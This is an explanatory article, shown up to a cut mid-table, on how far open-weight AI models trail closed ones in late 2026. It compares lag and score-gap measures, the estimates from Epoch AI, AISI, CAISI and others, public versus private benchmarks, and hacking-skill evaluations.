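# The capability gap between open and closed AI models, and whether it can be extrapolated linearly

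## What does it mean to say that open models are behind?

The capability gap between open and closed AI models is the difference in performance between the best models that anyone can download and the best models that outsiders can use only through the developer's own service. Open models generally score lower, and people who follow the field usually describe them as some number of months behind. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, put the average gap at four months for January to May 2026. But "behind" can refer to several measurements, and a forecast of when open models will catch up depends heavily on which one the forecaster uses.

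A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how it turns an input into an output. An open-weight model is one whose weights other people can download, run and modify on their own machines. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) ranked Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, first among open-weight models as of early December 2026, and Amazon's Ergo first among the American ones. A closed model is one whose developer keeps the weights. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra are closed, so customers send requests to the company's computers and get answers back. Some closed models are never released outside the company. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) sets out seven levels of access, from models that nobody outside the company can use to models whose weights, data and code are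 all available without restrictions. It notes that people often call the four most restrictive levels "closed".

Open source, in the usual sense, requires the training code and an account of the training data as well as the weights, under a licence that lets anyone use the model for any purpose. None of the sixteen notable open releases in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) comes with the required account of its training data. This matters little for comparing capability, since a downloaded model gets the same score whether or not its training data is public.

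The scores come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for marking them, so that evaluators can give every model the same test. MATH Level 5, for instance, consists of hard competition problems, and the score is the share that a model solves. OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, solved 82% of them, and an open-weight model that Meta had released seven weeks earlier solved 50%, according to Epoch AI's *o1-preview* page. One benchmark covers only a narrow range of skill, so some organisations combine many into a single number. Epoch AI estimates its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from many benchmarks of differing difficulty, and the testing company Artificial Analysis publishes indexes of its own.

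To compare open and closed models over time, an analyst draws a "best so far" curve for each group. Each curve includes only the models that beat every earlier model in their group, so it stays flat until the next record and then steps up. This leaves out most releases. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that only 23 of 324 open models had set a record on one Artificial Analysis index by June 2026.

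The upper curve is the closed frontier, the best score that any closed model has reached by a given date. It normally includes only models that the public can use. Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and Epoch AI notes that leading laboratories sometimes hold back their strongest work for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. Including those models could only raise the frontier, so a gap calculated from public models is best read as a minimum.

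### Score gap and time lag

The distance between two curves on a chart can be measured vertically or horizontally. Here, the vertical distance is the score gap, which is the difference between the best closed and best open scores on the same date. The horizontal distance is the time lag, which is the time between a closed model first reaching a given level and an open model reaching it. The figures in this table are invented and use a scale with no maximum.

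| Date | Best closed score | Best open score | Score gap | Closed models first reached the open score in | Time lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January, year 1 | 40 | 30 | 10 | July, year 0 | 6 months |
| July, year 1 | 50 | 40 | 10 | January, year 1 | 6 months |
| January, year 2 | 60 | 50 | 10 | July, year 1 | 6 months |
| July, year 2 | 80 | 60 | 20 | January, year 2 | 6 months |
| January, year 3 | 100 | 80 | 20 | July, year 2 | 6 months |

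In January of year 2, the best closed model scores 60 and the best open model scores 50, a score gap of 10 points. Closed models first reached 50 the previous July, so the time lag is six months. Closed models then start gaining 20 points every half-year instead of 10. The score gap doubles to 20 points, but the lag is still six months. Whether the gap grew in year 2 therefore depends on whether it is measured in points or in months. If closed progress slows down, the score gap shrinks without any extra effort by open developers.

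Measuring the gap in months has one clear advantage over measuring it in points. A month means the same thing on every benchmark, whereas ten points on a test of school mathematics can't be compared with ten points on the ECI. But the time lag changes in jumps because it depends on release dates. The formula yaroslavvb uses for the lag is D − T, where D is the release date of an open model with a given score and T is the first date on which any closed model had scored at least as high.

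The lag at a given level of capability is fixed once an open model reaches that level, but the answer to "how far behind are open models today?" grows by a day every day until an open model sets a new record, and then drops. Raschka's figures for 3 December 2026, from an Artificial Analysis index built for comparisons over time, illustrate the difference. Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points, 31 more than Kimi K3.1 Pro's 337. An earlier Claude model had reached Kimi's level 64 days before Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November. By 3 December, the lag at that level was still 64 days, but open models were 93 days behind because 29 days had passed without a better one.

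A figure from one day can therefore make open models look closer or further behind than they usually are. Epoch AI avoids this by averaging. For every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the open model with the highest ECI score and found the last date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. The mean of those daily lags is the four months given above, and the mean score gap over the same period was 8 ECI points.

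### Looking back and looking forward

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of a model trained to reason at length before answering, in ChatGPT and to trusted customers (*Learning to reason with LLMs*, 2024). The Chinese company DeepSeek (2025) released R1, a reasoning model with open weights, 130 days (about 4.3 months) later, on 20 January 2025. Raschka finds the same interval for R1 on the index he uses.

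The two models are only roughly equal in capability, so the calculated lag is approximate. DeepSeek claimed that R1 performed on par with o1, the finished model that followed the preview, and the lag would be shorter if measured from o1's release. On WeirdML, a benchmark of unfamiliar machine-learning tasks, R1 did not fully catch up, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*. Still, 4.3 months is a reasonable figure for how long an open model took to reach roughly that level.

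Open models can be described as 4.3 months behind in either January 2025 or September 2024. The backward-looking lag is dated to January 2025, when R1 was released, because closed models had reached R1's level 4.3 months earlier. The forward-looking lag is dated to September 2024, when o1-preview was released, because open models then took 4.3 months to match it. The same interval therefore appears at different points on a chart of the gap over time, depending on which definition is used.

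Most people who ask about the gap want to know the forward-looking lag, which is how long it will take an open model to do what the best closed model can do now. Nobody can measure this lag until an open model does catch up. The lag from September 2024 turned out to be 4.3 months, but nobody knew that at the time.

Estimating the forward-looking lag from the levels open models have already matched also tends to make recent lags look too short. Suppose closed models reached ten new levels over a summer, and by autumn open models have matched three of them, each within two months. The average lag for those three is two months. The other seven might take a year, but they are missing from the average because open models haven't matched them yet. Backward-looking estimates, which date each lag by the open release, avoid this error because they only average intervals that have already ended. Most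 published estimates are backward-looking for that reason.

The drawback is that a backward-looking lag describes how quickly open developers matched older closed models, which may have been easier to match than the current ones. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) encountered this problem in mid-2026 when it tested models' hacking skills. On short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June, did about as well as the best closed models of February, a lag of four months. In April, however, two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps AISI had seen since it began testing in 2023. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* warns that the lag behind the February models does not predict whether open models will repeat those jumps.

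### A fixed level and a moving frontier

"When will open models catch up?" can mean two things. It can mean when an open model will reach a fixed level, such as 368, the best closed score on Raschka's chart in December 2026. It can also mean when open models will reach parity, with the best open model equal to the best closed model on the same date. By the time an open model scores 368, the best closed model may well score 400, in which case open models would have reached the fixed level but be no nearer to parity.

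News coverage often reports that an open model has "matched" a closed one without mentioning how old the closed one is. In June 2026, GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the index that yaroslavvb used, level with GPT-5.4, which came out 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60.

A claim of parity also needs to state its measure, because an open model can beat a closed one on one benchmark and trail on another. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reported in November 2026 that Kimi K3.1 Pro beat GPT-6 Astra on a benchmark of financial research. A month later, the same Kimi model was 31 points behind the closed leader on Raschka's broader index.

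The relationship between the two forecasts is easiest to see if the lag never changes. Let C(t) be the closed frontier at time t, O(t) the best open score, and L the lag. A constant lag means that O(t) = C(t − L), so open models today are where closed models were L ago. If closed models reached some level at time T, open models reach it at T + L. This holds for every level, so open models will eventually be able to do anything that closed models can do.

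Parity requires O(t) = C(t). Under a constant lag, this means C(t − L) = C(t), so the closed frontier must not have risen during the last L months. If closed developers set at least one new record in every period of L months, open models never catch up. In the invented table, open models pass 40, 50, 60 and 80 on schedule but are behind on every date.

Open models can catch up in two ways. If the closed frontier stalls for longer than the lag, open models draw level until a closed model sets the next record. With a four-month lag, a five-month pause would be enough. The lag can also shrink to zero, and a forecast of lasting parity implies that it will. A steady lag, even one of only four months, is no evidence for that forecast.

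### Who uses these forecasts

The time lag is most directly useful in computer security. AISI treats it as preparation time, when defenders with access to the strongest closed systems can find and fix weaknesses before attackers can download an equally capable model with no working safeguards. Defenders need a fixed-level forecast, because a hospital securing its network against the hacking skills of Mythos Preview isn't helped by learning that closed models have since moved further ahead. Governments also follow the score gap. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the highest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at its release but was still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

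Regulators also care about dates, because nobody can recall weights once they are public. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, propose a tiered system in which a developer may release a more capable model openly only after a risk assessment and a demonstration of safety. Such rules have to be in place before open models reach the level that worries the regulator. The score gap matters too, because it affects what Bengio and colleagues call marginal risk, which is how much a release adds to the danger that existing models already pose. An open model that trails the closed frontier may add little by that standard, although they caution that small additions can accumulate into a large one. The lag also measures how long rules that apply only to closed models remain effective. The White House's voluntary framework provides for cyber risk reviews of certain closed frontier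 models but reportedly did not cover open ones as of August 2026, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. A capability reviewed in a closed model could then appear, after the lag, in an open model that nobody has reviewed.

Companies that buy AI services mostly want to know when a cheaper open model will be good enough for a particular job. Gillin (2026), in *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI*, describes firms that used to send every request to a top closed model and now match the model to the task. One software executive told him that using frontier models for routine work was like "chartering a jet to cross the street". Another, whose company built its own benchmark of office tasks, said that open-weight and frontier models achieved almost the same accuracy on it. A buyer with work like that needs a fixed level of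 capability, which open models may already have passed. A firm whose business depends on having the most capable model available needs to know whether open models have reached parity, and a short time lag does not settle that question.

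## How far behind are open models in late 2026, and why do measurements disagree?

Estimates published between May and December 2026 put the best open models from just over one month to ten months behind the best closed ones. The newest, from Raschka on 3 December, is about three months. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, measured hacking skill in October. The government tester CAISI (2026) put the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in May, and its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) likened a newer open model to a closed one from six months earlier. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) used two indexes and got very different lags for the same model. A May study of 17 benchmarks found open models almost twice as far behind on private tests as on public ones.

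| Source | Date | Test and open model | Lag | Rule for "caught up" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Dec 2026 | Artificial Analysis index; Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days | A closed model had reached the same score; the count runs to 3 December |
| Barry | Oct 2026 | Index of hacking benchmarks; GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months | The closed frontier had stood at the same score |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking tasks and simulated networks; GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4–7 months | Performance similar to an older closed model's |
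| CAISI | July 2026 | 15 benchmarks; GLM-5.2 | About 6 months | Estimated ability similar to an older closed model's |
| scaling01 | July 2026 | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index; Kimi K3 | 1.2–1.6 months | Score falls between those of two older closed models |
| scaling01 | July 2026 | ECI; Kimi K3 | 4.4–5.3 months | Score falls between those of two older closed models |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | ECI; best open model on each day | 4 months | Open model wins at least 5% of paired comparisons |
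| Epoch AI | May 2026 | ECI; best open model on each day | 6 months | Open model has the higher estimated score |
| 17-benchmark study | May 2026 | 9 public benchmarks | 4–6 months | Open model passes a set score that a closed model passed earlier |
| 17-benchmark study | May 2026 | 8 private benchmarks | 8–10 months | Open model passes a set score that a closed model passed earlier |
| CAISI | May 2026 | 16 benchmarks; DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months | Estimated ability similar to an older closed model's |

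CAISI did not state a lag for GLM-5.2. The six months is the time between the release of GPT-5.2, the closed model CAISI found comparable, on 11 December 2025 and the release of GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. Mozilla's estimate of 4.4 months also belongs in the middle of the table. It is based on the length of task that models can complete, and Tom's Hardware reported it in September in *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

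### How Epoch AI arrives at four months

The four-month average is probably the most widely quoted figure, and it depends on a lenient rule. For each day, Epoch AI measured the lag back to the last date when the record-holding closed model was not significantly better than the best open one, then averaged those lags.

The word "significantly" matters because an ECI score is an estimate. Kimi K2.6, an open model released on 20 April, scored 151.6, and Gemini 3 Pro, a closed model from the previous November, scored 153.5. A different selection of benchmark results might have reversed their order. To see how often that would happen, Epoch AI used a bootstrap, a standard way of estimating uncertainty. It drew a new set of benchmark results at random from the existing set, so that some results appeared more than once and others dropped out, and then recalculated every model's score. It repeated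 this many times to produce alternative versions of the index.

Two models are compared within each resample, which removes errors they share. If a resample happens to raise both scores by five points, for example, the difference between them stays the same. The separate uncertainty intervals, which were 148.4 to 159.3 for Kimi K2.6 and 150.8 to 161.4 for Gemini 3 Pro, give little evidence of which model is better.

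An open model counts as having caught up with an older record-holder if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of the versions, which is a low bar. When Epoch AI instead required the open model's estimated score to be higher than the record-holder's, the average lag rose from four months to six.

The average score gap of 8 ECI points (90% interval 7 to 11) can be used to check the lag. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models came out. At that rate, 8 points is just under seven months of progress, and the interval is roughly six to nine months. Epoch AI also said the gap is similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

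Both conversions are rough, because new records arrive in jumps and OpenAI wasn't always in the lead. Still, they fit the six-month lag much better than the four-month one. The four-month figure measures how recently the closed frontier was statistically hard to tell apart from the best open model. Six months is the better estimate of how long ago closed models first reached the level open models have now.

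The lenient rule also makes the measured lag depend on how uncertain the scores are. The strict and lenient figures differ by two months, or a little over 2 ECI points, which is roughly how far an open model could fall short and still pass the lenient rule. If evaluators ran more benchmarks on the same models, the uncertainty would shrink, fewer open models would pass by chance, and the measured lag would rise from four months towards six.

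An earlier study by Epoch AI, from October 2025, found an average lag of three months and a gap of about 7 points for the period since January 2023. The later figure of 8 points may not mean that the gap grew, because the scale changed between the two studies. The October study compared its 7 points to the difference between o3 and GPT-5. The best scores for those two models were 144.2 and 150.0 in the October data, nearly 6 points apart, but 147.3 and 150.0 in the May data, less than 3 points apart. Only the estimates of the models' ability had changed. Comparisons in points are therefore reliable only within one edition of the index.

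### Kimi K3 and the choice of test

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Several people evaluated it within days, so their results show how much the estimated gap between open and closed models can change when only the test changes.

Moonshot's own results suggested hardly any gap. It published scores on 35 benchmarks, and by scaling01's count K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. All three closed models were less than two months old. But 24 of the 35 benchmarks covered vision or agentic work, in which a model carries out a task over many steps. None covered hacking or very long documents, and few involved difficult mathematics.

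The lag scaling01 calculated was 1.2 to 1.6 months on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which an outside company runs, and 4.4 to 5.3 months on the ECI. K3 was behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was already seven months old, in early results on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems.

Each pair of numbers comes from the two closed models whose scores were nearest to K3's. On the ECI, K3 fell between GPT-5.3-Codex, released on 5 February, and GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March. The lag is 5.3 months counting from the weaker model and 4.4 counting from the stronger. Most trackers, including Raschka's, count from the first closed model that scored at least as high, which gives the shorter lag. scaling01 also drew smooth trend lines through all the leading American and Chinese models and measured the distance between the lines. That raised the lags to 2.9 months on the Artificial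 Analysis index and 6.1 on the ECI, because one unusually strong release has little effect on a trend line.

Choosing between nearest models and trend lines changes the estimated gap by about a month, while the choice of index changes it by more than three. scaling01 attributes the difference between indexes to what they contain. Agentic work and short coding problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, which, unlike the ECI, doesn't account for how difficult each benchmark is. On this view, the Artificial Analysis index measures everyday usefulness and the ECI measures general ability, and K3 is closer to the frontier in usefulness than in general ability.

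Some numerical evidence supports this. The two indexes usually agree closely, and K3's Artificial Analysis score would normally correspond to an ECI of about 158.3, but scaling01 calculated 155.5 from individual benchmark results. The 2.8-point difference is equivalent to more than two months of frontier progress. scaling01's estimate was preliminary, with a 90% interval from 153.9 to 158.2, and it may be slightly too high because some of the benchmark results came from Moonshot.

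Estimates also differ within Artificial Analysis's own data. In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, Dborin (2026) repeated the lag calculation separately for 18 of the company's benchmarks and found an average of just under five months, well above what the headline index suggested at the time.

The newest figure, Raschka's 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, also comes from an Artificial Analysis index, although one designed for comparisons over time. If K3.1 Pro resembles its predecessor, the ECI would probably show a longer lag. The figure also covers only one Chinese developer. The leading American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on the same chart.

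Measuring the lag to the date an open model's weights are published, rather than the date the model is first available, can add a few weeks. Moonshot offered K3 through its own service from 16 July but planned to publish the weights only by 27 July, according to a joint evaluation by UK AISI / CAISI (2026). In the 11 days between, K3 was in practice a closed model. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that in August Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls. A two-week delay makes little difference to an estimated lag of seven months, but it is a large part of a lag of six weeks.

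Not everyone who downloads the best open model can run it. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla lists a configuration for serving it that uses at least 64 specialised chips. Tom's Hardware describes a chart of hardware needs in which the best open model that fits on one server scores 10 points below the top score, and the best that fits on one graphics processor scores 23 points below. All the lags in the table are for the strongest open model on any hardware, so they understate the lag for a company with a single server.

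### Public and private tests

A developer can study a public benchmark, train models on similar questions and even train on the answers by accident, all of which is much harder with a private one. If open developers benefit more from public questions than closed developers do, public benchmarks will understate the gap.

The study of 17 benchmarks used the same method for public and private tests. For each benchmark, the researchers set a series of threshold scores, usually five percentage points apart, and measured the time between the first closed model crossing a threshold and the first open model doing so. Each threshold that both had crossed gave one lag, dated to the open model's release. After removing unsuitable cases, they had about 110 lags, and they drew one smoothed curve through those from the nine public benchmarks and another through those from the eight private ones. In May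 2026 the public curve showed a lag of roughly 4 to 6 months, and the private curve roughly 8 to 10.

Removing the unsuitable cases took some judgement. A threshold lag is correct only if the benchmark's operators tested the models that would have crossed the threshold first, and often they had not. When an important model was missing and would probably have changed the lag substantially, the researchers discarded the data point. Claude Opus 4.7 made most of these decisions. The researchers checked them by hand and overruled some, each time restoring a data point it had rejected.

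The method also tends to give longer lags than Epoch AI's for a reason unrelated to private questions. If closed models first score 30% on a test in January, 35% in April and 40% in July, and an open model scores 41% in October, the open model crosses all three thresholds at once, with lags of nine, six and three months. The average lag is six months, but the open model was only three months late at the highest threshold it crossed. Kimi K2.5, for example, contributed a lag of about ten months on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract visual puzzles, because it was the first open model to reach a level that closed models had reached about ten months earlier. The model itself was less than ten months behind the frontier.

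For this reason, the 8 to 10 months can't be compared directly with Epoch AI's 4 or 6 months. The comparison between public and private tests is more reliable because the same threshold rule produced both numbers. That comparison leaves a difference of about four months to explain.

One explanation is that open developers aim more of their training at public tests than closed developers do. They might choose training methods that raise benchmark scores, or generate practice questions that resemble the benchmark's. The lag measured on public tests would then be too short, while the lag measured on private tests would be about right. Epoch AI considers this explanation plausible and warns that its own estimate of four months may be too low as a result.

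CAISI's work on DeepSeek V4 Pro is the best evidence for this. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, the model was about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were roughly two months old. CAISI committed itself in advance to a set of benchmarks, ran them and found the model similar to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. The scores show where the six months went:

| Benchmark | Questions | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
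|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Public | 90% | 91% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | Public | 97% | 92% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | Public | 74% | 79% |
| PortBench (software) | Private | 44% | 60% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | Semi-private | 46% | 63% |

The open model scores close to or above Opus 4.6 on the public tests, but 16 and 17 points below it on the two tests whose questions CAISI or its partners keep private. This pattern fits training towards public tests, but it could also arise because the private tests are harder. Both models score close to or above 90% on two of the three public tests, so those two could not show a large difference.

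GLM-5.2 followed the same pattern two months later. Z.ai placed the model's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which was then less than three weeks old. CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. GLM-5.2 scored 42% on that benchmark, no better than DeepSeek V4 Pro.

Contamination is a related explanation. Public questions and their answers circulate on the internet, so a developer who filters training data carelessly will accidentally include some of them. If closed developers filter more thoroughly, contamination also makes the lag measured on public questions too short. No one can tell contamination from deliberate practice by scores alone, but the difference hardly matters for measuring the gap.

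Other explanations, including one about hosting, suggest instead that private tests overstate the lag. Evaluators with secret questions don't want to send them to an open model's developer, so they usually rent the model from another company that promises not to keep the data. WeirdML, METR's task tests and FrontierMath all use outside hosts for this reason. These hosts sometimes run a model with small faults that lower its scores. Closed models always run on their developers' preferred systems, so poor hosting can lower only open models' scores.

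Faulty hosting may lengthen some of the private lags, but it is unlikely to account for the whole four months. CAISI installed the weights of both DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 on servers it controlled and first confirmed that it could reproduce each developer's own score on GPQA-Diamond. It still found DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind. Prompting choices also affect scores. On the mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai recommends for GLM-5.2, and without it the scores fell by 5 to 10%.

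Chance also makes open models look further behind than they are. A model's benchmark score varies somewhat from run to run, and the first model to cross a threshold is often one that had a good run. Most benchmark operators test more closed models than open ones, so the closed group has more chances at a lucky early crossing. This inflates the measured lag on both public and private tests, so it can explain the difference between them only if the imbalance is greater on private tests.

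Finally, some private tests are less private for closed developers than for open ones. OpenAI has had access to FrontierMath material. Evaluators who run ARC-AGI puzzles on a closed model have to send the puzzles to its developer's servers. If that exposure raised closed models' scores, they crossed the thresholds earlier than they otherwise would have, and the lag measured on private tests overstates the real gap.

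The data is also uneven in quality. Only six of the 17 benchmarks, three public and three private, have scores from a single independent evaluator that tested every model under comparable conditions. The older public data, from tests such as MMLU, consists largely of scores that developers reported for their own models. All three benchmarks classed as reasoning tests are private, so part of the apparent effect of privacy could be due to the subject tested.

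The true figure for general capability probably lies between the two curves. CAISI's results are a reason to place it nearer the private one, because they show a large shortfall on unseen tasks with the hosting problem removed. The 17-benchmark study speculates that the gap in real work is wider still, because developers train on the easily graded tasks that end up in both types of benchmark, and because the large closed companies learn more from paying customers. None of the measurements here tests this.

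### Hacking skill

Several groups have separately measured the gap in computer hacking, and their results are easier to compare because the subject is the same. AISI used two kinds of test in July 2026. One is a set of 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill, at four levels of difficulty from technical beginner to expert. The other is a set of simulated computer networks, in which a model has to plan and carry out a long attack by itself. The network with published results takes 32 steps to complete, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

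On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 lagged by four months and DeepSeek V4 Pro by five. On the network, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which came out almost seven months earlier. AISI's headline range of four to seven months combines these results. Its internal tests had shown a lag of six to ten months during most of 2025.

The upper end of AISI's headline range describes the best open model but understates DeepSeek V4 Pro's lag on the network. V4 Pro did worse there than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a closed model that was seven months older and not among the leaders in hacking. Closed models must have passed V4 Pro's level even earlier, so its lag on that test was more than seven months.

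The wider lag on long attacks is plausible but less certain than the lag on short tasks, partly because AISI has far fewer test networks than tasks. When a model stops partway, it is also unclear from the record whether it lacked the technical skill for the next step or had lost track of a long plan. AISI made no special effort to maximize the open models' performance, so it expects their real ability to be slightly higher than measured.

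It also gave every model the same allowance of tokens, the units of text a model reads and writes. A full run on the network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Giving every model the same allowance in dollars would also be a valid test, but it would let the open models make many more attempts and might shorten the measured lag.

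CAISI's separate evaluation produced a result similar to AISI's on short tasks. CAISI found GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which was released 131 days (4.3 months) earlier. Its overall assessment suggested a gap of about six months, so GLM-5.2 was somewhat closer to the frontier in hacking than in general. CAISI tested the closed models with their outer layer of safeguards switched off to measure their full capabilities. Ordinary customers would encounter more refusals, so the closed models' practical advantage for them is smaller than the test scores imply.

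The first results for Kimi K3 came in late July, when UK AISI / CAISI found it better than GLM-5.2 but well short of the strongest closed models. They did not convert the gap into months. On AISI's 32-step network attack, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the leading American models. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models completed it in six or seven. On ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks, K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%.

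The gap is wider for the most severe outcome that ExploitBench records than for the total score. K3 achieved that outcome in none of the 41 tasks, while the strongest closed models achieved it in 20 on average. An open model can thus come closer in overall score while lacking the ability that worries defenders most. However, the evidence on K3 is thin, because the evaluators had to estimate its overall hacking ability from this one benchmark. GLM-5.2 also scored 21% rather than 24% in an earlier CAISI run of the same benchmark, so some of K3's 8-point lead over it could be noise.

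In October, Barry ranked GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models on Epoch AI's Cyber ECI, six to seven months behind the closed frontier. That lag is longer than the four months AISI found on short tasks and close to the seven it found on the simulated network. The Cyber ECI combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of which, according to Epoch AI, test how well a model can construct attacks, while AISI's short tasks cover a broader mix of skills.

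Part of the increase may reflect timing. If the lag is measured from GLM-5.3's announcement in August, it goes back to January or February 2026, around the release of Opus 4.6. GLM-5.2 had already matched Opus 4.6 on AISI's short tasks in June. The large jumps by Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 came after Opus 4.6, in April. An open model that improves without reaching the April level is still compared with the February models, so the lag grows each month.

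### A range for late 2026

The estimates agree better when they all measure the lag from the first closed model to reach a given level to the release of an open model with the same estimated ability, with no allowance for statistical noise. By this measure, Epoch AI's general figure is about six months. CAISI's evaluations give eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro and six for GLM-5.2, and Kimi K3's score on the ECI gives a little over four. The hacking evaluations range from four to seven months. A September test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly, listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, gives about seven months.

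Most of the evidence on general capability puts open models four to eight months behind closed ones, and six months is a reasonable single figure. The Artificial Analysis indexes show a smaller gap of one to three months for the Kimi K3 family. The private benchmarks show eight to ten months, partly because the threshold method includes old gaps at lower scores that an open model closes on the way to a higher score.

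The range is based mainly on models from the first eight months of the year. It includes Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open model in December, only through the kind of index that gave its predecessor the shortest lag. That model may have moved the gap towards the lower end of the range. CAISI's estimates of eight months in May and six in July don't show that the gap narrowed, because the test suites differed. The suite for DeepSeek V4 Pro included the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, on which that model did badly, and the suite for GLM-5.2 did not.

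Differences in definition, which analysts could remove by agreeing on a rule, explain a modest share of the spread in estimates from one month to ten. Epoch AI's tolerance for statistical noise lowers its estimate by two months. Counting to today instead of to the release date added a month to Raschka's figure for K3.1 Pro, and counting to an announcement instead of to the release of the weights removes up to two weeks. Averaging over every threshold that an open model crosses adds an unmeasured amount.

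The larger share of the disagreement comes from what the tests contain. Under one rule, the lag is about four months longer on private tests than on public ones. Under another, Kimi K3's lag is more than three months longer on the ECI than on the Artificial Analysis index. Some of that reflects faults in the testing, such as leaked questions and badly hosted models. The rest exists because the lag really does differ between kinds of work, and better measurement would not remove it. K3 was about six weeks behind on the coding and agentic tasks that dominate one index, and at least seven months behind on hard mathematics.

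## Has the gap been shrinking since 2023?

In November 2024, Epoch AI reported that the best open models were about one year behind the best closed ones, with lags of 5 to 22 months depending on the benchmark. That estimate is now out of date, since it was published about two months after OpenAI released o1-preview and before DeepSeek released R1.

The gap appears to have shrunk by two-thirds, from a year in the November 2024 report to the four months Epoch AI found for early 2026, but much of that drop must come from a change of method. In October 2025, Epoch AI put the average lag since January 2023 at three months. Nearly two-thirds of that period came before the November 2024 report, so if open models had been a year behind throughout those 22 months, the average could not have been much below eight months. The lags of individual models give a better idea of the real trend.

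### The lag from Llama 2 to Kimi K3.1 Pro

Meta released Llama 2 70B in July 2023, four months after GPT-4. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026, for the research firm SemiAnalysis) calls it the first open model to approach the frontier, but it was still far behind. Averaged over four tests from that period, covering school mathematics, short programming problems, trivia and academic knowledge, Llama 2 scored 39.9, while GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker model than GPT-4, scored 75.7. Epoch AI recorded 25% for Llama 2 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions with four options each, which is the same as guessing.

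Open models reached GPT-4's level with Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released on 23 July 2024. In 2024, Epoch AI put that model 16 months behind GPT-4. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* also found that more than a year passed before 405B matched GPT-4 on WeirdML.

DeepSeek V3 followed in December 2024, seven and a half months after GPT-4o, and came within two points of it on the SemiAnalysis average. By then closed developers had moved on to reasoning models. Phi-4 was the best downloadable model in Epoch AI's tests at the time, and OpenAI's o1 beat it by 20 percentage points on GPQA-Diamond and 29 on MATH Level 5.

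R1 arrived four weeks after V3 and closed much of that distance, though sources disagree about how much. Raschka counts R1 as level with o1-preview. Cloutier and colleagues found it 12.1 points behind, and on their tests the gap closed only with an updated version, R1-0528, in May 2025. Neither version matched o1 on WeirdML. Three Chinese models from mid-2025, Qwen3, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, matched DeepSeek on that benchmark but did not surpass it, so open models still had not matched o1 there after 11 months.

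The gap then widened in the second half of 2025, from about 2 points to about 9 in four months on Epoch AI's ECI. Alibaba's Qwen3 scored 145.3 in July, two points below xAI's closed Grok 4. Kimi K2 Thinking scored 145.1 in November and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 144.6 in December, no better than Qwen3 given the uncertainty in each score. Google's Gemini 3 Pro meanwhile raised the closed frontier to 154.0.

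Open developers narrowed the gap again in 2026 with several Chinese releases. The table gives low and high estimates of the lag for six major open models released since 2024.

| Open model | Released | Shorter estimate | Longer estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | Raschka: 71 days | Epoch AI in 2024: 16 months |
| DeepSeek V3 | December 2024 | Cloutier and colleagues: 7.5 months | yaroslavvb: 9.8 months |
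| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | Raschka: 4.3 months | Cloutier and colleagues: not yet level with o1-preview |
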